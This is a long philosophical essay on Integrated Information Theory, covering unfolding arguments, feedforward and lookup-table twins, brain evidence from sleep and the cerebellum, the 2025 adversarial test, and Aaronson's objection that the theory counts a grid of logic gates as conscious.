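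The verdict on twins therefore depends on how good an explanation IIT is, and on whether the claims that set it apart from other theories hold up in humans. Physicists accept much of what general relativity implies about the interior of a black hole, even though nobody could send back a measurement from there, because the theory's distinctive predictions have succeeded outside. Proponents of IIT could reason the same way if their theory had comparable successes.

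Herzog and colleagues also argue that IIT undermines itself. If integrated information can vary freely while reports stay the same, then experience makes no difference to what people say, and nobody can trust reports of experience. Yet the theory's five starting properties come from such reports. Tononi and Boly reject the first step. They maintain that only what exists for itself can truly cause anything, so a person's experience, not her neurons, causes her actions. On that view, her experience causes her report of the flash, and the twin's identical words have another cause.

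It is coherent to treat reports as good evidence of experience even if a network could produce the same reports without the matching experience. Similarly, a signature can be good evidence that someone signed a cheque, even though a forger could have made the same marks, if there is some reason to think forgery is rare. Proponents of IIT need a comparable reason to think that words and experience normally go together in brains. IIT's mathematics does not provide one, because it allows a network to report a cat while a device inside it smells ham.

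### What brains show so far

The proponents' favourite example is the cerebellum. It holds 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons, according to Tononi and Koch, and people who lose part or nearly all of it walk unsteadily and slur their speech but do not complain that their consciousness has diminished. Its wiring is modular and mostly feedforward, so it is the closest thing in the human body to the networks that score at or near zero under IIT.

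Other theories can account for the same fact. A workspace theorist can say that the cerebellum does not broadcast information to the rest of the brain, and a recurrent processing theorist can point to the same lack of feedback that IIT relies on. The patients' reports are also evidence only that the cerebellum contributes nothing to the patient's own experience. If its modules had separate experiences, she would not notice losing them. Tononi and Boly do allow for many tiny complexes outside the main one, but they call these "ontological dust" and do not regard them as conscious in any meaningful sense.

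Sleep provides better evidence because the same brain is conscious at one time and not at another. Neurons keep firing in deep sleep, so activity alone cannot explain why consciousness fades. Albantakis attributes the loss of consciousness to how neurons interact. In deep sleep they become bistable, switching between two states, which breaks up communication across the cortex. In a seizure they are so saturated with activity that they stop responding to one another.

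Researchers tested this by sending a magnetic pulse through the skull and recording the brain's electrical response. In awake people, the pulse sets off a long pattern that spreads widely and differs from place to place. In deep sleep and under several anaesthetics, the response stays local or looks much the same everywhere. The researchers then compressed the recording, as one would a computer file, to calculate a number called the perturbational complexity index. A varied response shrinks less than a repetitive one, so it gets a higher score. By 2014, according to Tononi and Koch, the index had fallen in everyone tested while unconscious.

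The ketamine patients do not respond to anything, but Boly reports that the index distinguishes their dreaming from unconsciousness, so it tracks more than responsiveness. The researchers set its threshold on people who could say whether they had been conscious, then applied it to patients who could not speak. Albantakis recommends this procedure, and it has given doctors a useful instrument. About 95 per cent of brain-injured patients who showed signs of purposeful behaviour, such as following an object with their eyes, had high values.

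The index provides little evidence for the zero score. Barrett and colleagues note that the results fit less ambitious versions of IIT equally well and arguably fit global workspace theory too, though they doubt that anyone would have invented the index without some version of IIT. The index supports what they call "weak" IIT, which looks for measurable correlates of consciousness in particular experiments, rather than "strong" IIT, which identifies experience with the theory's quantities everywhere.

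The unrolled network described earlier shows why the index cannot support the strong claim. If an experimenter disturbed the first row and then recorded row 1 after one step, row 2 after two, and so on, she would get exactly the response that the original network gives to the same disturbance. The index would therefore be the same for both networks, although the unrolled one has a phi of zero.

#### Silent neurons

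IIT also makes predictions that most other theories do not share. Under IIT, a silent neuron can contribute to experience as much as an active one, for the same reason that a ring of units can be conscious while all of them are off. Many neuroscientists assume instead that a neuron contributes by firing and passing on a signal. Tononi and Koch predict that a nearly silent cortex could support an experience, perhaps the awareness without content that some meditators describe. They also predict that if researchers used a drug or light to make the silent neurons unable to fire, those neurons would stop contributing, even though their activity would be the same as before.

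Some early results agree with the first prediction. Boly describes advanced meditators who report a vivid sense of presence with no thoughts, objects or sense of self, and says that recent recordings link this state to widespread reductions in activity in the cortex and the thalamus, a relay structure deep in the brain. However, the activity is reduced rather than absent, and the meditators can describe the state only afterwards, from memory. Albantakis says that the prediction about silent and disabled neurons is still being evaluated, in an experiment planned by Olcese and colleagues.

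That experiment will be hard to interpret whatever it finds. Suppose a researcher disables a group of neurons that would have stayed silent throughout. Every other neuron then fires exactly as it would have, including those that control the mouth, so the person says the same thing. Her report can change only if the disabled neurons would otherwise have fired at some point, for instance when the researcher asked her a question. But then the firing differs between the two conditions, and a rival theorist can attribute the new report to that difference, so the unfolding argument also applies within a single brain.

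#### Connections and the feeling of space

IIT's most detailed account of a particular experience concerns space. Barrett and colleagues explain the experience of space with a sheet of neurons, each connected to its neighbours. Splitting a patch of adjacent neurons in two severs connections, so the patch has causes and effects that its halves lack, and it counts as one element of the sheet's cause-effect structure. A set of scattered neurons does not count, because it can be divided along its gaps without severing any connections. The patches overlap and contain one another as the spots in a visual scene do, and proponents identify the feeling of extended space with this pattern of overlaps. Parts of the visual cortex are laid out like this sheet. This account is one reason Tononi is willing to call a bare grid of logic gates conscious.

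If the account is right, changing the connections between neighbouring neurons should change how space feels, even if the neurons' activity stays the same. Song, Haun and Tononi (2017) tried to do this by training participants with two dots flashed repeatedly at the same moment in two places, which should strengthen the connections between the neurons that respond to them. Afterwards, participants judged the two places to be closer together, as IIT predicts. However, the experimenters inferred the change in connections from the training and did not observe it, and stronger connections would normally alter activity as well. A functionalist can also accept the result, since the participants' judgements, and so their behaviour, had changed.

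Ellia and colleagues also predict that people who lose the connections between neighbouring neurons in these areas would experience a smaller space and not notice it. There is a partial precedent in some patients with damage to the visual cortex, who lose half of their visual space, in imagination as well as in sight, and discover it only indirectly. In a companion study, Grasso and colleagues simulated two networks that fix their gaze on a target equally well. One is a grid with connections between neighbours, and the other is a map, whose units keep their spatial arrangement but have no such connections. Only the grid has the structure that IIT associates with space. If a disease slowly turned a person's grids into maps without affecting her performance on any test, proponents of IIT would have to say that her experience of space was disappearing.

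### The adversarial test of 2025

In an adversarial collaboration, supporters of competing theories agree on an experiment and on their predictions before anyone sees the data. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Cogitate Consortium, Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) did this for IIT and the leading version of workspace theory. Its authors include Tononi, Koch and Boly, as well as Stanislas Dehaene, who developed the workspace theory. Participants looked at clearly visible pictures for different lengths of time while researchers scanned their brains or, in some patients, recorded from electrodes inside the skull.

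IIT's supporters had predicted that areas at the back of the cortex would carry information about the picture for as long as the person saw it, and that early and later visual areas there would stay synchronised. The consortium found sustained information there but not sustained synchrony, and it counted the missing synchrony against IIT. Some predictions made by workspace theory's supporters also failed, including a burst of frontal activity when a picture disappeared.

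Boly disputes how much the missing synchrony shows. She says that the researchers formally tested that prediction only with electrodes inside the skull, and that across all patients just 12 of these were in early visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. The Bayes factors were between 1.2 and 1.4, meaning the data were only 1.2 to 1.4 times as likely if there was no synchrony as if there was some, which is close to no evidence either way. Boly supports the theory and had a part in the study, but these figures are a fair reason to call this test inconclusive.

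The experiment has almost no bearing on feedforward twins. Every participant's brain contained loops, and nobody calculated phi. The predictions about the back of the cortex depend on assumptions about which brain areas have the most integrated wiring, so their failure might show only that those assumptions are wrong. The zero score for a loopless network follows from the formula and would not change. A failed prediction about the frontal cortex would not refute functionalism either, since the relevant function could take place elsewhere.

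### Why intelligence and integration evolved together

If systems that behave identically can differ in phi, proponents have to explain why phi and behaviour seem to be linked in animals. Part of their answer comes from the simulated evolution that Albantakis cites. The experimenters start with simple artificial creatures, sometimes called animats, whose small networks of logic gates connect sensors to motors. They let the creatures attempt a task, copy the more successful ones with random changes to their wiring, and repeat. In one series of experiments, creatures evolved over 60,000 generations to find their way through mazes. Tononi and Koch report that the better adapted a creature was, the higher the integrated information of the main complex in its network.

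In a more controlled experiment, published in 2014 by Albantakis and her colleagues, creatures had to catch some falling blocks and avoid others in a game resembling Tetris. Integrated information rose as the creatures adapted, and it rose more in harder versions of the game, especially those in which a creature had to remember what it had sensed earlier. Loops let a network do the same task with fewer units, so selecting for success when units are limited also favours integration.

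The experimenters rewarded only success at the task, so phi was a by-product. Tononi and Koch say that IIT does not address what experience is for, just as physics does not address what mass is for. The explanation also implies that the link between intelligence and phi should fail when an engineer can add extra units, because loops are then unnecessary. The link in animals therefore gives no reason to expect one in machines.

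The maze experiments support this less directly than they appear to. Edlund and colleagues published the original study in 2011, three years before the theory adopted the one-way cut. The measure in use at the time could give feedforward networks a positive score, so a rise in it does not by itself show that evolution favored loops. The 2014 experiment avoids this problem by using the newer measure.

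A larger gap concerns the content of experience. Selection for economy can explain why an animal's brain has a high phi, but proponents also need human reports to describe the experience correctly, and the simulations don't show that they do. A creature may evolve loops that help it catch blocks, but nothing in the results indicates that its structure corresponds to an experience of blocks. Tononi and Boly call a correspondence between the contents of experience and the environment "matching", but a demonstration that evolution produces matching, and that reports then follow it, would do far more to answer the example of the cat and the ham.

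### The dispute over whether IIT is science

In September 2023, after the consortium released its first results, more than 100 academics signed an open letter that called IIT pseudoscience. The signatories, who took the name IIT-Concerned, thought the experiment had given IIT undeserved credit because it did not test the theory's fundamental claims. The New York Times (2025) quotes their statement that researchers have "a duty to protect the public from scientific misinformation".

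The argument reached *Nature Neuroscience* in March 2025. In *What Makes a Theory of Consciousness Unscientific?*, IIT-Concerned, Klincewicz and Cheng (2025) argue that IIT is unscientific because its core claims are untestable even in principle. In *Consciousness or pseudo-consciousness?*, Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues (2025) reply that the theory accounts for the presence and quality of consciousness in objective, testable terms. They dismiss the open letter as having "much fervor and little fact" and argue that the attack reveals a crisis in the dominant approach, which treats consciousness as a kind of computation. In a third comment, Gomez-Marin and Seth (2025) assess the pseudoscience charge and look for constructive lessons for the field.

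IIT's verdict on twins is untestable if a test means comparing a prediction with a report, but the theory as a whole has testable consequences. The consortium tested a prediction about synchrony, and the result could have clearly contradicted IIT. The prediction about disabled neurons is also specific enough to fail. Tononi and colleagues' strongest confirmed result is that the complexity index falls when people lose consciousness. Other theories can also account for this, so IIT still lacks a success of its own that would support its more surprising claims.

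A crisis in functionalism, if there is one, is not evidence for IIT either. Functionalists are in the same position over the twin, since no report could show that it is conscious. Hoel, who had proposed the substitution argument with Kleiner, is one of the 22 signatories of the reply by Tononi and colleagues, so he evidently thought that a theory could face the argument and still be scientific.

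## Which kind of functional equivalence matters

Some researchers accept neither side whole. They doubt that behaviour alone settles whether a system is conscious, and they also doubt that IIT has found the right thing to add. Much of their disagreement comes down to what two systems must have in common before anyone should conclude that their experiences are the same. "Functionally equivalent" can mean at least four things, each more demanding than the one before:

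- The systems give the same outputs for a set time, whatever inputs they receive.
- They give the same outputs for ever.
- They have the same state-transition diagram, so every overall state of one has a partner in the other with the same outputs and matching successors.
- Every part of one has a partner in the other with the same causal role, so changing a part has the same consequences as changing its partner.

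The pairs of systems that critics and defenders of IIT have built reach different grades.

| Pair of systems | Highest grade they reach | Where the match ends |
|---|---|---|
| Parity network and four-unit chain of He and colleagues | None of the four | They match at a delay of two steps only |
| Recurrent network and unrolled twin | Same outputs for a set time | After the twin's last row |
| Recurrent network and lookup table | Same outputs for a set time | After the longest input sequence in the table |
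| Feedforward network with and without the high-phi device of Doerig and colleagues | Same outputs for ever, some steps later | The device has no partner in the original |
| Hanson and Walker's same-size twins, and the three coin counters | Same state-transition diagram | Switching a single unit can lead to different states |
| Small network and its computer simulation | Same causal role for every simulated part | The computer's physical parts have other roles |

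Most unrolled twins eventually stop matching the original network, so a functionalist who requires a permanent match could reject them on purely functional grounds. But a twin that matched a person for two hundred years would diverge only after she was dead, and it is hard to see why its behavior then should determine whether it feels anything now.

Phi can differ between systems that share a state-transition diagram, but not between systems whose physical units match part by part, because the calculation then starts from the same table of transition probabilities. So proponents of IIT also think that some kind of organisation determines whether a system is conscious. They disagree with functionalists about how closely the organisation must match and what counts as a part. They also add a condition about scale, because dividing one of the systems into smaller units might give it a higher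 phi and so a different complex.

A match on a single summary number guarantees much less. *System-level nonequivalence between integrated information and expected free energy* (2026) compares two noisy networks in which each unit copies one other unit, forming a single ring in one network and several separate rings in the other. Both networks have about 0.57 bits of expected free energy, which some theories of the brain use to rate what a system can expect to happen next. But the single ring has a system phi of about 0.49 ibits, while the network of separate rings has zero.

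### Holding one part still

Unfolding preserves a network's outputs, but scientists can also test how a system reacts to interference. Usher (2021), in *Refuting the unfolding-argument on the irrelevance of causal structure to consciousness*, argues that recurrent and feedforward networks may be equivalent only in their static functions from input to output, and not in their patterns over time or their reactions when someone alters their structure.

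The point about time works against the approximation theorems, which concern fixed inputs, but not against unrolling, which matches the original step by step. The point about structure is stronger, and a toy system from Kanai and Ma's *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) illustrates it. The system has two on/off units, x and y, and one input. At each step, x takes y's previous value, and y turns on if exactly one of x and the input was on. The output is x. If both units start off and the input stays off, they stay off.

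Now suppose someone holds y on. From the next step x is on and stays on, so the outputs are 0, 1, 1, 1. The unrolled network has a separate copy of y for each step. If they hold only the first copy on, x turns on at step 1, off at step 2 and on again at step 3, so the outputs are 0, 1, 0, 1. To get the original network's result, they would have to hold every copy on.

However, a brief change does have a counterpart in the twin. If she switches y on for an instant in the original, the outputs run 0, 1, 0, 1, just as they do when she switches on the first copy in the twin. The same is true of any unit at any step, because the twin has a copy of that unit for that step. The twin therefore matches the original event by event, but it has no lasting component that plays y's role throughout. Someone who denies on functional grounds that the twin has experience has to explain why it matters that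 a single physical component plays that role at every step.

Critics of IIT also have an answer to lasting interference. Doerig and colleagues count stimulation of the brain as just more input. A builder can therefore give each unit of the original network an extra input for an electrode, then unroll the enlarged network so that the electrode's signal reaches every copy of the unit. Damage can be treated the same way, as a permanent signal that switches off a connection. The unrolled twin then responds correctly to every intervention the builder planned for, but it may not respond correctly to others, such as a surgeon cutting a wire in an unexpected place. Usher is right that unfolding does not produce equivalence under all interventions, but a builder can prepare a twin for any particular set of interventions.

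Differences in organisation also arise without anyone planning them. He and colleagues studied 30 recurrent networks that had learned to track, without error, whether a sequence contained an odd number of ones. To find the units that carried the answer, the researchers replaced the activity of a few units in one run with the same units' activity from another, and checked whether the output changed to match the run the activity came from. The smallest group that succeeded in more than 90 per cent of trials had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. Networks of the same type, trained on the same task and giving the same outputs, therefore still differed in their inner organisation.

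### Networks whose connections keep changing

Connections in the brain strengthen and weaken with use, a property called plasticity. *A Caveat Regarding the Unfolding Argument*, a 2026 journal article, presents proofs that rapid plasticity destroys the functional equivalence between recurrent and feedforward networks. The proofs consider dependence on history, the flow of information, reactions to disturbance, the growth of complexity and limits on resources. They compare the plastic network with a static feedforward network, whose connections never change. The article claims that the unfolding argument leaves researchers free to investigate whether plasticity matters for consciousness, but not that plasticity is necessary for it.

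The obvious reply is that a connection's strength is part of what a network stores, and unrolling reproduces everything a network stores. For example, a detector might respond only to the first touch because its connection to the skin starts at strength 1 and drops permanently to 0 after a touch. In a loop-free version, an ordinary unit represents the strength at each step. The unit for step 1 is on if there was no touch at step 0, and the unit for step 2 is on if the unit for step 1 was on and there was no touch at step 1. The detector for each step turns on if that step's strength unit is on and a touch arrives. The connections in this network never change, yet it gives the same responses as the original for as many steps as it has rows.

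The method works for any network in which a fixed rule determines the next state from the present state and the input. Loop-free gates can compute that rule, and a builder can chain one copy of them for each time step. The state includes the connection strengths, so a network with n on/off units and m connections of b bits each has n + mb bits of state. With ten units and 100 connections of 8 bits each, that is 810 bits. The network's loop-free twin for 300 steps needs about 244,000 units to store the states, plus the gates between them. Without plasticity, 3,010 units would be enough to store the states.

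Any proof that plasticity rules out a loop-free twin must therefore restrict the twin in some way. If the twin may not carry earlier inputs forward, it fails, but it would also fail to match a recurrent network with fixed connections. If the match has to last for ever, the twin can fail, but so does a loop-free copy of the alarm that stays on after one press, even though the alarm has no plasticity. Limits on size are a real obstacle for an engineer, but Doerig and colleagues never claimed that anyone could build an unfolded brain.

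A finite set of on/off units, however, cannot exactly store a connection strength that can take infinitely many values. Cabessa and Siegelmann (2014), in *The Super-Turing Computational Power of Plastic Recurrent Neural Networks*, find that plastic networks can exceed the power of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, but their result allows the connections to change in any way. Synapses are noisy, so a brain probably could not use infinitely fine differences in strength, and a network with finitely many states always has a twin for a finite time. Plasticity makes that twin much larger. It also gives an experimenter one more internal difference to look for, since only the original's connections change.

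### A machine that looks up its answers

So far, the twins have been equivalent in their outputs. The philosopher Ned Block argued in 1981 that intelligence depends on the kind of processing behind the behaviour. He imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation of some limited length. When a person types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way and prints the next line. It would pass any conversational test of that length, but Block thought it plainly had no intelligence, because people had worked out all its answers beforehand.

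Block's conclusion was about intelligence, but many functionalists extend it to consciousness. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025) distinguish the function a system computes, the method it uses, and the physical structure that carries out the method. Two programs can compute the same sorting function using different methods, one by repeatedly swapping neighbouring items and the other by sorting smaller lists and merging them. Campero and colleagues point out that "computational functionalism" can refer to the function or to the method. They associate the first reading with Alan Turing, who proposed judging a machine's intelligence by its conversation, and the second with more recent philosophers, including David Chalmers.

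The lookup machine and the person it imitates are equivalent on the first reading but not on the second, so a functionalist who adopts the second can deny that the machine is conscious. This does not settle whether the unrolled twin is conscious, although it gets the same grade in the table as the lookup machine. The twin applies the original's rules to the original's states in the same order. Programmers often speed up a program by writing out a loop as a list of repeated instructions, and they do not think this changes the method. Someone who cares about method can therefore hold that the unrolled twin has experience and the lookup machine does not. That person would disagree with IIT about the twin, and with anyone who judges by outputs alone about the machine.

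It is harder to say whether Hanson and Walker's twins use the same method as the originals. They have the same pattern of transitions between overall states, but their gates follow different rules, so the answer depends on whether a method is defined by those transitions or by what the individual gates do.

### Replacing a brain piece by piece

Chalmers argued in 1995 that two systems have the same experience if their functional organization matches in enough detail. Suppose surgeons replace a woman's neurons one at a time with silicon chips, and each chip responds to its neighbours exactly as the old neuron did. She talks and acts as before. If the all-silicon woman has no experience, then her experience either vanished at a single replacement or faded gradually. Chalmers found it hard to believe that replacing one neuron could end her experience. But if it faded, there was a stage at which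 she saw a faint pink and sincerely reported a bright red, while thinking as clearly as ever. He found that hard to believe too, and concluded that her experience most likely stays.

This is the fading qualia argument, where "qualia" means the felt qualities of experience. The dancing qualia argument concerns a change in what experience is like. Suppose replacing one part of the brain would turn her experience of red into an experience of blue. A surgeon installs the silicon circuit beside the original tissue, with a switch between them. Each time he flips it, the colour she experiences changes, yet she notices nothing, because the rest of her brain receives the same signals from either circuit. Both arguments rely on such a life being implausible, and neither shows that it is logically impossible.

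Chalmers concludes that systems with the same fine-grained functional organisation have the same experiences. Ma and Kanai (2026) note in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* that sharing this organisation requires the same causal pattern among internal states, not just the same machine table.

The unrolled twin falls outside this principle. Each chip permanently takes over one neuron's job, but the twin has a separate stand-in for each neuron at every step, so one-for-one replacements can't turn a brain into its twin. The principle also covers only systems with the same organisation, which it holds have the same experience. It leaves open whether systems with different organisations do too, so a person can accept Chalmers's argument and still think that the twin experiences nothing.

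#### Unfolding a brain region by region

A critic of IIT can adapt Chalmers's method by replacing larger pieces of the brain at a time, starting with the feedforward hearing implant and going on to the visual areas and the rest. But replacing each region with its own feedforward implant would not make the whole brain feedforward. Signals would still run from the visual implant to the hearing implant and back, so the brain would contain loops, and the proof that feedforward networks score zero would not apply.

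To reach the twin, the surgeon has to unroll regions together, along with the connections between them. She can begin with the hearing areas, then unroll the hearing and visual areas as one block, and enlarge the block until it includes the whole brain. Loops remain as long as some old tissue both sends signals to the block and receives signals from it, and the last loop disappears only near the end.

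Nobody has calculated how phi would change along the way. The remaining tissue might have a higher phi than any set that includes part of the block. That tissue alone would then be the complex, and experience would lose whatever the unrolled areas had contributed. Phi must reach zero when the last loop is removed. IIT therefore allows some mixture of fading and sudden loss of experience while the woman's reports stay the same, and Chalmers found both outcomes hard to believe.

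As with the hearing implant alone, the argument is strongest while the areas she uses to judge and remember are still her own. Once the block includes the areas she uses to judge, someone who thinks the twin has no experience can say that it has no beliefs about its experience either, and so no mistaken ones. Chalmers can resist this reply better than the critic can, because his chips preserve the organisation of the judging areas as well as their outputs.

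The same procedure works with lookup tables. The surgeon could replace the hearing areas with a table, then use a larger table for both the hearing and visual areas, and continue until the woman is Block's machine with a body. Her reports would never change. If gradual replacement shows that an unfolded brain is conscious, it also shows that the table is conscious. Anyone who thinks the table has no experience must accept that experience can disappear at some stage without any change in what the woman says. Herzog and colleagues call this kind of split between experience and report "dissociative epiphenomenalism" and treat it as a fatal defect of IIT. A functionalist who thinks the method of computing matters to consciousness must explain the same split.

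### Integration as a marker or as a requirement

One response is to claim less for integrated information. Barrett and colleagues trace this more modest idea to the dynamic core hypothesis, which Tononi and the neuroscientist Gerald Edelman proposed in the late 1990s. Every experience is a whole, and is one of an enormous number that a person could have had. Tononi and Edelman expected the brain activity behind experience to be similarly unified and varied. They did not say that such activity was sufficient for consciousness, a claim introduced with IIT in 2004.

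Proponents of weak IIT return to this idea. They look for correlates that help to explain what an experience is like as well as accompany it. They make no claim about feedforward twins, so the unfolding argument does not apply to their view. But they also cannot say anything about a twin, or about any other system very unlike the ones they have studied.

Even as a marker, integration can't be measured in the brain as a single quantity. Barrett and colleagues insist that the measures in use are proxies for phi, not approximations to it. An approximation has a known limit on its error, as when physicists use Newton's theory in place of Einstein's to calculate a rocket's path. A proxy has no known limit, because no exact formula connects it to the quantity it stands for, as when economists use national income to stand for living standards. The measures used on the brain are proxies because the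 formula for phi gives no definite answer there. It requires the probability of each next state given the present state alone, but in the usual descriptions of the brain the next state also depends on earlier ones. When researchers tried several proxies on simple models, the same adjustment often raised one and lowered another, so each proxy needs its own check against people who can report whether they were conscious.

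Integration could also be read as necessary for consciousness but not sufficient. Aaronson's circuits are then not a problem for the theory, since a high phi would not by itself make a matrix multiplier conscious. But a functionally equivalent feedforward network would still lack experience because it lacks integration, and none of its reports could confirm or refute that, so the unfolding problem remains in full.

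### Organisation without an interpreter

Ma and Kanai developed a different position, intrinsic computational functionalism, to answer the objection that computation exists only relative to an observer. The same record of changing voltages can stand for Beethoven's Fifth Symphony or a list of share prices, depending on who reads it, and it would be odd if consciousness depended on such a choice. Ma and Kanai reply that an observer decides what a voltage stands for but not whether it opens a gate.

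Ma and Kanai set two conditions for any computational property on which consciousness might depend. First, the system must have the property no matter how anyone labels its states, just as a triangle keeps its angles when someone swaps the axes of the graph. Second, the property must lie in how the system's variables constrain one another, which can be seen in how they would respond to interference. Ma and Kanai say both conditions are necessary but not sufficient for consciousness, even together.

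Kanai and Ma earlier defined a system's functional states by its outputs alone. Two internal states counted as the same if they would lead to the same outputs after every possible sequence of inputs. They now regard that definition as incomplete because it puts a recurrent system, a lookup table and an unfolded network in one class. This overstates the problem for the unfolded network. Their toy system keeps a running tally of all its past inputs, which no loop-free network can match indefinitely, so a definition that covers input sequences of every length already distinguishes the toy system from its unfolded version.

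Kanai and Ma's revised definition also includes interventions on internal parts and readings of those parts. Under this definition, the recurrent toy system and its unrolled twin differ, because only the recurrent system has a lasting y to read or hold fixed. Kanai and Ma prove that if consciousness depends on organisation in this sense, any two systems with the same organisation have the same conscious properties, even if one is a computer simulation. They acknowledge that this follows almost immediately from the definitions. They leave open whether a lasting component matters for experience, so their framework distinguishes the unrolled twin from the recurrent system without implying that the twin is unconscious.

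Kanai and Ma disagree with proponents of IIT about the simulation pair, which is the hardest in the table to classify. IIT's analysis of a computer begins with its hardware units. Kanai and Ma object that this choice comes from outside the system, and that the system's real units might be combinations of hardware elements. They also do not assume exclusion, so a system could have experience at more than one scale. A simulated brain might then be conscious at the scale of its simulated neurons, whatever IIT implies about the chips.

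Silent neurons are a problem for Kanai and Ma's account. They want to exclude idle machinery, such as the spare parts in a thought experiment by the philosopher Tim Maudlin, which would be used only if the input had been different. They argue that these parts do not belong to the organisation that matters because removing them would leave the present activity unchanged. But removing a neuron that stays silent throughout may also leave the activity unchanged. If so, they must either exclude the neuron too, and disagree with IIT about silent neurons, or find another reason to exclude Maudlin's spare parts.

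*From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) accepts that causal organisation exists independently of any observer but denies that it is enough for consciousness, which it considers a process of living metabolism in which an organism continually produces and maintains itself. Even a perfect part-by-part match would then be insufficient, so the woman with silicon neurons would lose her experience while insisting that nothing had changed. Kanai and Ma reply to biological views in general that if metabolism matters, it is part of the organisation that a copy must reproduce. They ask their opponents what living tissue contributes that no other material could.

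## Whether a grid of logic gates refutes the theory

The circuits in Aaronson's 2014 objection do nothing that anyone would call intelligent, yet under the theory a large enough one is more conscious than a person. Tononi accepted this kind of conclusion, even for a square grid of XOR gates, and defended it in a 14-page essay, *Why Scott should stare at a blank wall and reconsider (or, the conscious grid)*. The grid's score varies between versions of phi, but this matters little here because, according to Aaronson's reply, Tononi set aside some quibbles about the calculation. The two men disagree about what may count as evidence against a theory of consciousness.

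### Clear cases before any theory

Aaronson asks IIT only for a rule that picks out which physical systems are conscious, and he calls finding such a rule the Pretty-Hard Problem. He does not ask IIT to explain why consciousness exists. He thinks no theory could, since one can always imagine a world with the same physical facts and no experience.

Nobody has an instrument that detects consciousness independently of a theory. In his 2019 slides, Aaronson says a rule for which systems are conscious can therefore be tested only by logic, simplicity, and agreement with how people use the word "conscious" in fairly clear cases. People who are awake are conscious, and so, probably to a lesser degree, are many animals. Rocks, walls, Microsoft Word and the error-correcting circuit in a DVD player are not. A theory would be useful for unclear cases such as fetuses, coma patients, fish and hypothetical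 AI systems.

Aaronson argues that the clear cases give the word "consciousness" its meaning, and compares it with continuity in mathematics. People called functions continuous for centuries before anyone had a precise definition, and the modern definition gives odd results for some odd functions. But if someone proposed a definition on which x² is discontinuous and a function that jumps at every whole number is continuous, mathematicians would conclude that it defined something else, rather than accept those results as a discovery about continuity. Similarly, if a new thermometer showed boiling water to be colder than ice, people would replace the thermometer, or even the theory behind it. Physicists did redefine heat as the motion of molecules, and Aaronson thinks they were entitled to because boiling water was still hotter than ice under the new definition.

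Aaronson does not mind if a theory gives thermostats a little consciousness. Virgil Griffith, who had just finished a doctorate under Koch, suggested that IIT's results are like Kelvin's discovery that even the coldest thing anyone has touched contains a lot of heat. Aaronson replied that he objected to the ranking. IIT rates a grid as far more conscious than a human brain but assigns no consciousness to things that seem much like the grid, as if Kelvin's theory had made an ice cube hotter than the Sun and a popsicle colder than the Sun.

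### Copernicus and the kettle

Tononi answers that common sense has been wrong before. For millennia people found it obvious that the Sun went round the Earth, until science corrected them. He argues that a theory of consciousness should therefore fit the facts, whatever people find obvious. Aaronson agrees that facts should override intuitions but asks which facts Tononi means, since researchers have not agreed on what "consciousness" refers to.

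Proponents of IIT can explain why a grid seems to feel nothing, just as Copernican astronomy explains why the Sun seems to move. Tononi and Koch (2015) observe that people ascribe consciousness to others who can describe their feelings or who look and behave roughly as they do, and become less confident as the resemblance fades. A grid of gates hardly resembles a person, so people would probably think it unconscious whether or not it was conscious. Their conviction is therefore weak evidence that it is unconscious. This weakens an objection to the claim that the grid is conscious, but gives no reason to believe the claim.

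Adam McKenty, a reader of Aaronson's blog, found a flaw in the comparison with heat. People can feel heat in many objects, but each person can directly observe only their own consciousness. If people could feel heat only in an electric kettle, they might conclude that hot things have a cord and a switch, which would be right about dishwashers and wrong about frying pans. Aaronson accepted the point but replied that heat should be compared with the observable signs that go with consciousness, such as intelligence. This reply saves the comparison but makes it a weaker objection to Tononi, because a grid clearly lacks intelligence, but Tononi claimed that it has experience, not that it is intelligent.

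Some of the clear cases are also more certain than others. Each person knows from the inside that they are conscious, and a theory that denied it would no longer be about consciousness. People only infer that a wall is unconscious, because it shows none of the usual signs. A theory that classes every familiar conscious being as conscious and adds a strange one is in a better position than a thermometer that gets boiling water wrong, although IIT puts the strange one at the top of the scale.

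Commenting on the original post, Chalmers distinguished between finding a theory that matches people's intuitions about which systems are conscious and finding one that correctly identifies which systems are conscious. Aaronson's Pretty-Hard Problem includes both tasks, because he wants the right answers and expects them to agree with common sense wherever common sense gives an answer. A theory could be correct without matching people's intuitions, but its supporters would then need another kind of evidence for it.

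Aaronson does not rule this out. In a later comment, he discussed a related oddity, that two systems might behave the same way though only one has experience. He said he could accept such a prediction if IIT's successes elsewhere forced him to, but he did not think they did. So he treats at least some intuitions as evidence that a good enough theory could outweigh, which is a milder position than his thermometer example suggests.

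### The cerebellum as a success

Tononi did claim successes for the theory. In the passages Aaronson quotes, he says a theory should first explain facts that are "reasonably established and non-controversial". His examples are that consciousness depends on the cortex and not on the cerebellum, whose modular wiring looks ill suited to integration, and that it disappears in dreamless sleep and in some seizures.

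Aaronson points out that nobody has observed a cerebellum to be unconscious. It might have a rich experience that the patient never knew about, and people might have experiences in dreamless sleep that they don't remember. Most neuroscientists would find these ideas absurd, but Tononi had just argued that absurdity was no objection to a conscious grid. If such judgments make the cerebellum evidence for IIT, they also make the grid evidence against it. Aaronson adds that he would be far more willing to call the cerebellum conscious than the grid, because he can imagine neuroscientists finding hidden intelligence in a cerebellum.

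Another reader gave probably the best defence of Tononi. Tononi had claimed that the cerebellum is not involved in *our* consciousness, the one that can describe itself, and patients' reports are direct evidence for that. IIT is supposed to pick out which neurons belong to the conscious system, so the reports can be used to test it. Aaronson had noticed the careful wording but thought it made no difference. In his view, the cerebellum supports IIT only if one also infers that it has no consciousness at all, and by the same standard the grid is at least suggestive evidence against the theory.

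The reader's defence answers the charge of inconsistency. If patients had lost most of their experience along with the cerebellum, that would have counted against IIT, whatever the cerebellum itself felt. The theory therefore passed a real test, although several rival theories pass it too. But the test concerns only where the borders of a person's consciousness lie. It does not bear on the claim that integrated information is enough for consciousness wherever it occurs, which is the claim that implies a grid is conscious.

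Dreamless sleep is harder to defend in this way. People woken from it often say that nothing was going on, but they would say the same if they had had an experience and instantly forgotten it. Griffith offered two replies on behalf of IIT, both based on the theory's axioms. Aaronson answered that he was asking whether one may check the axioms by comparing their consequences with what people already believed. Tononi seemed willing to make that comparison when it favored the theory.

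### From seeing a wall to being one

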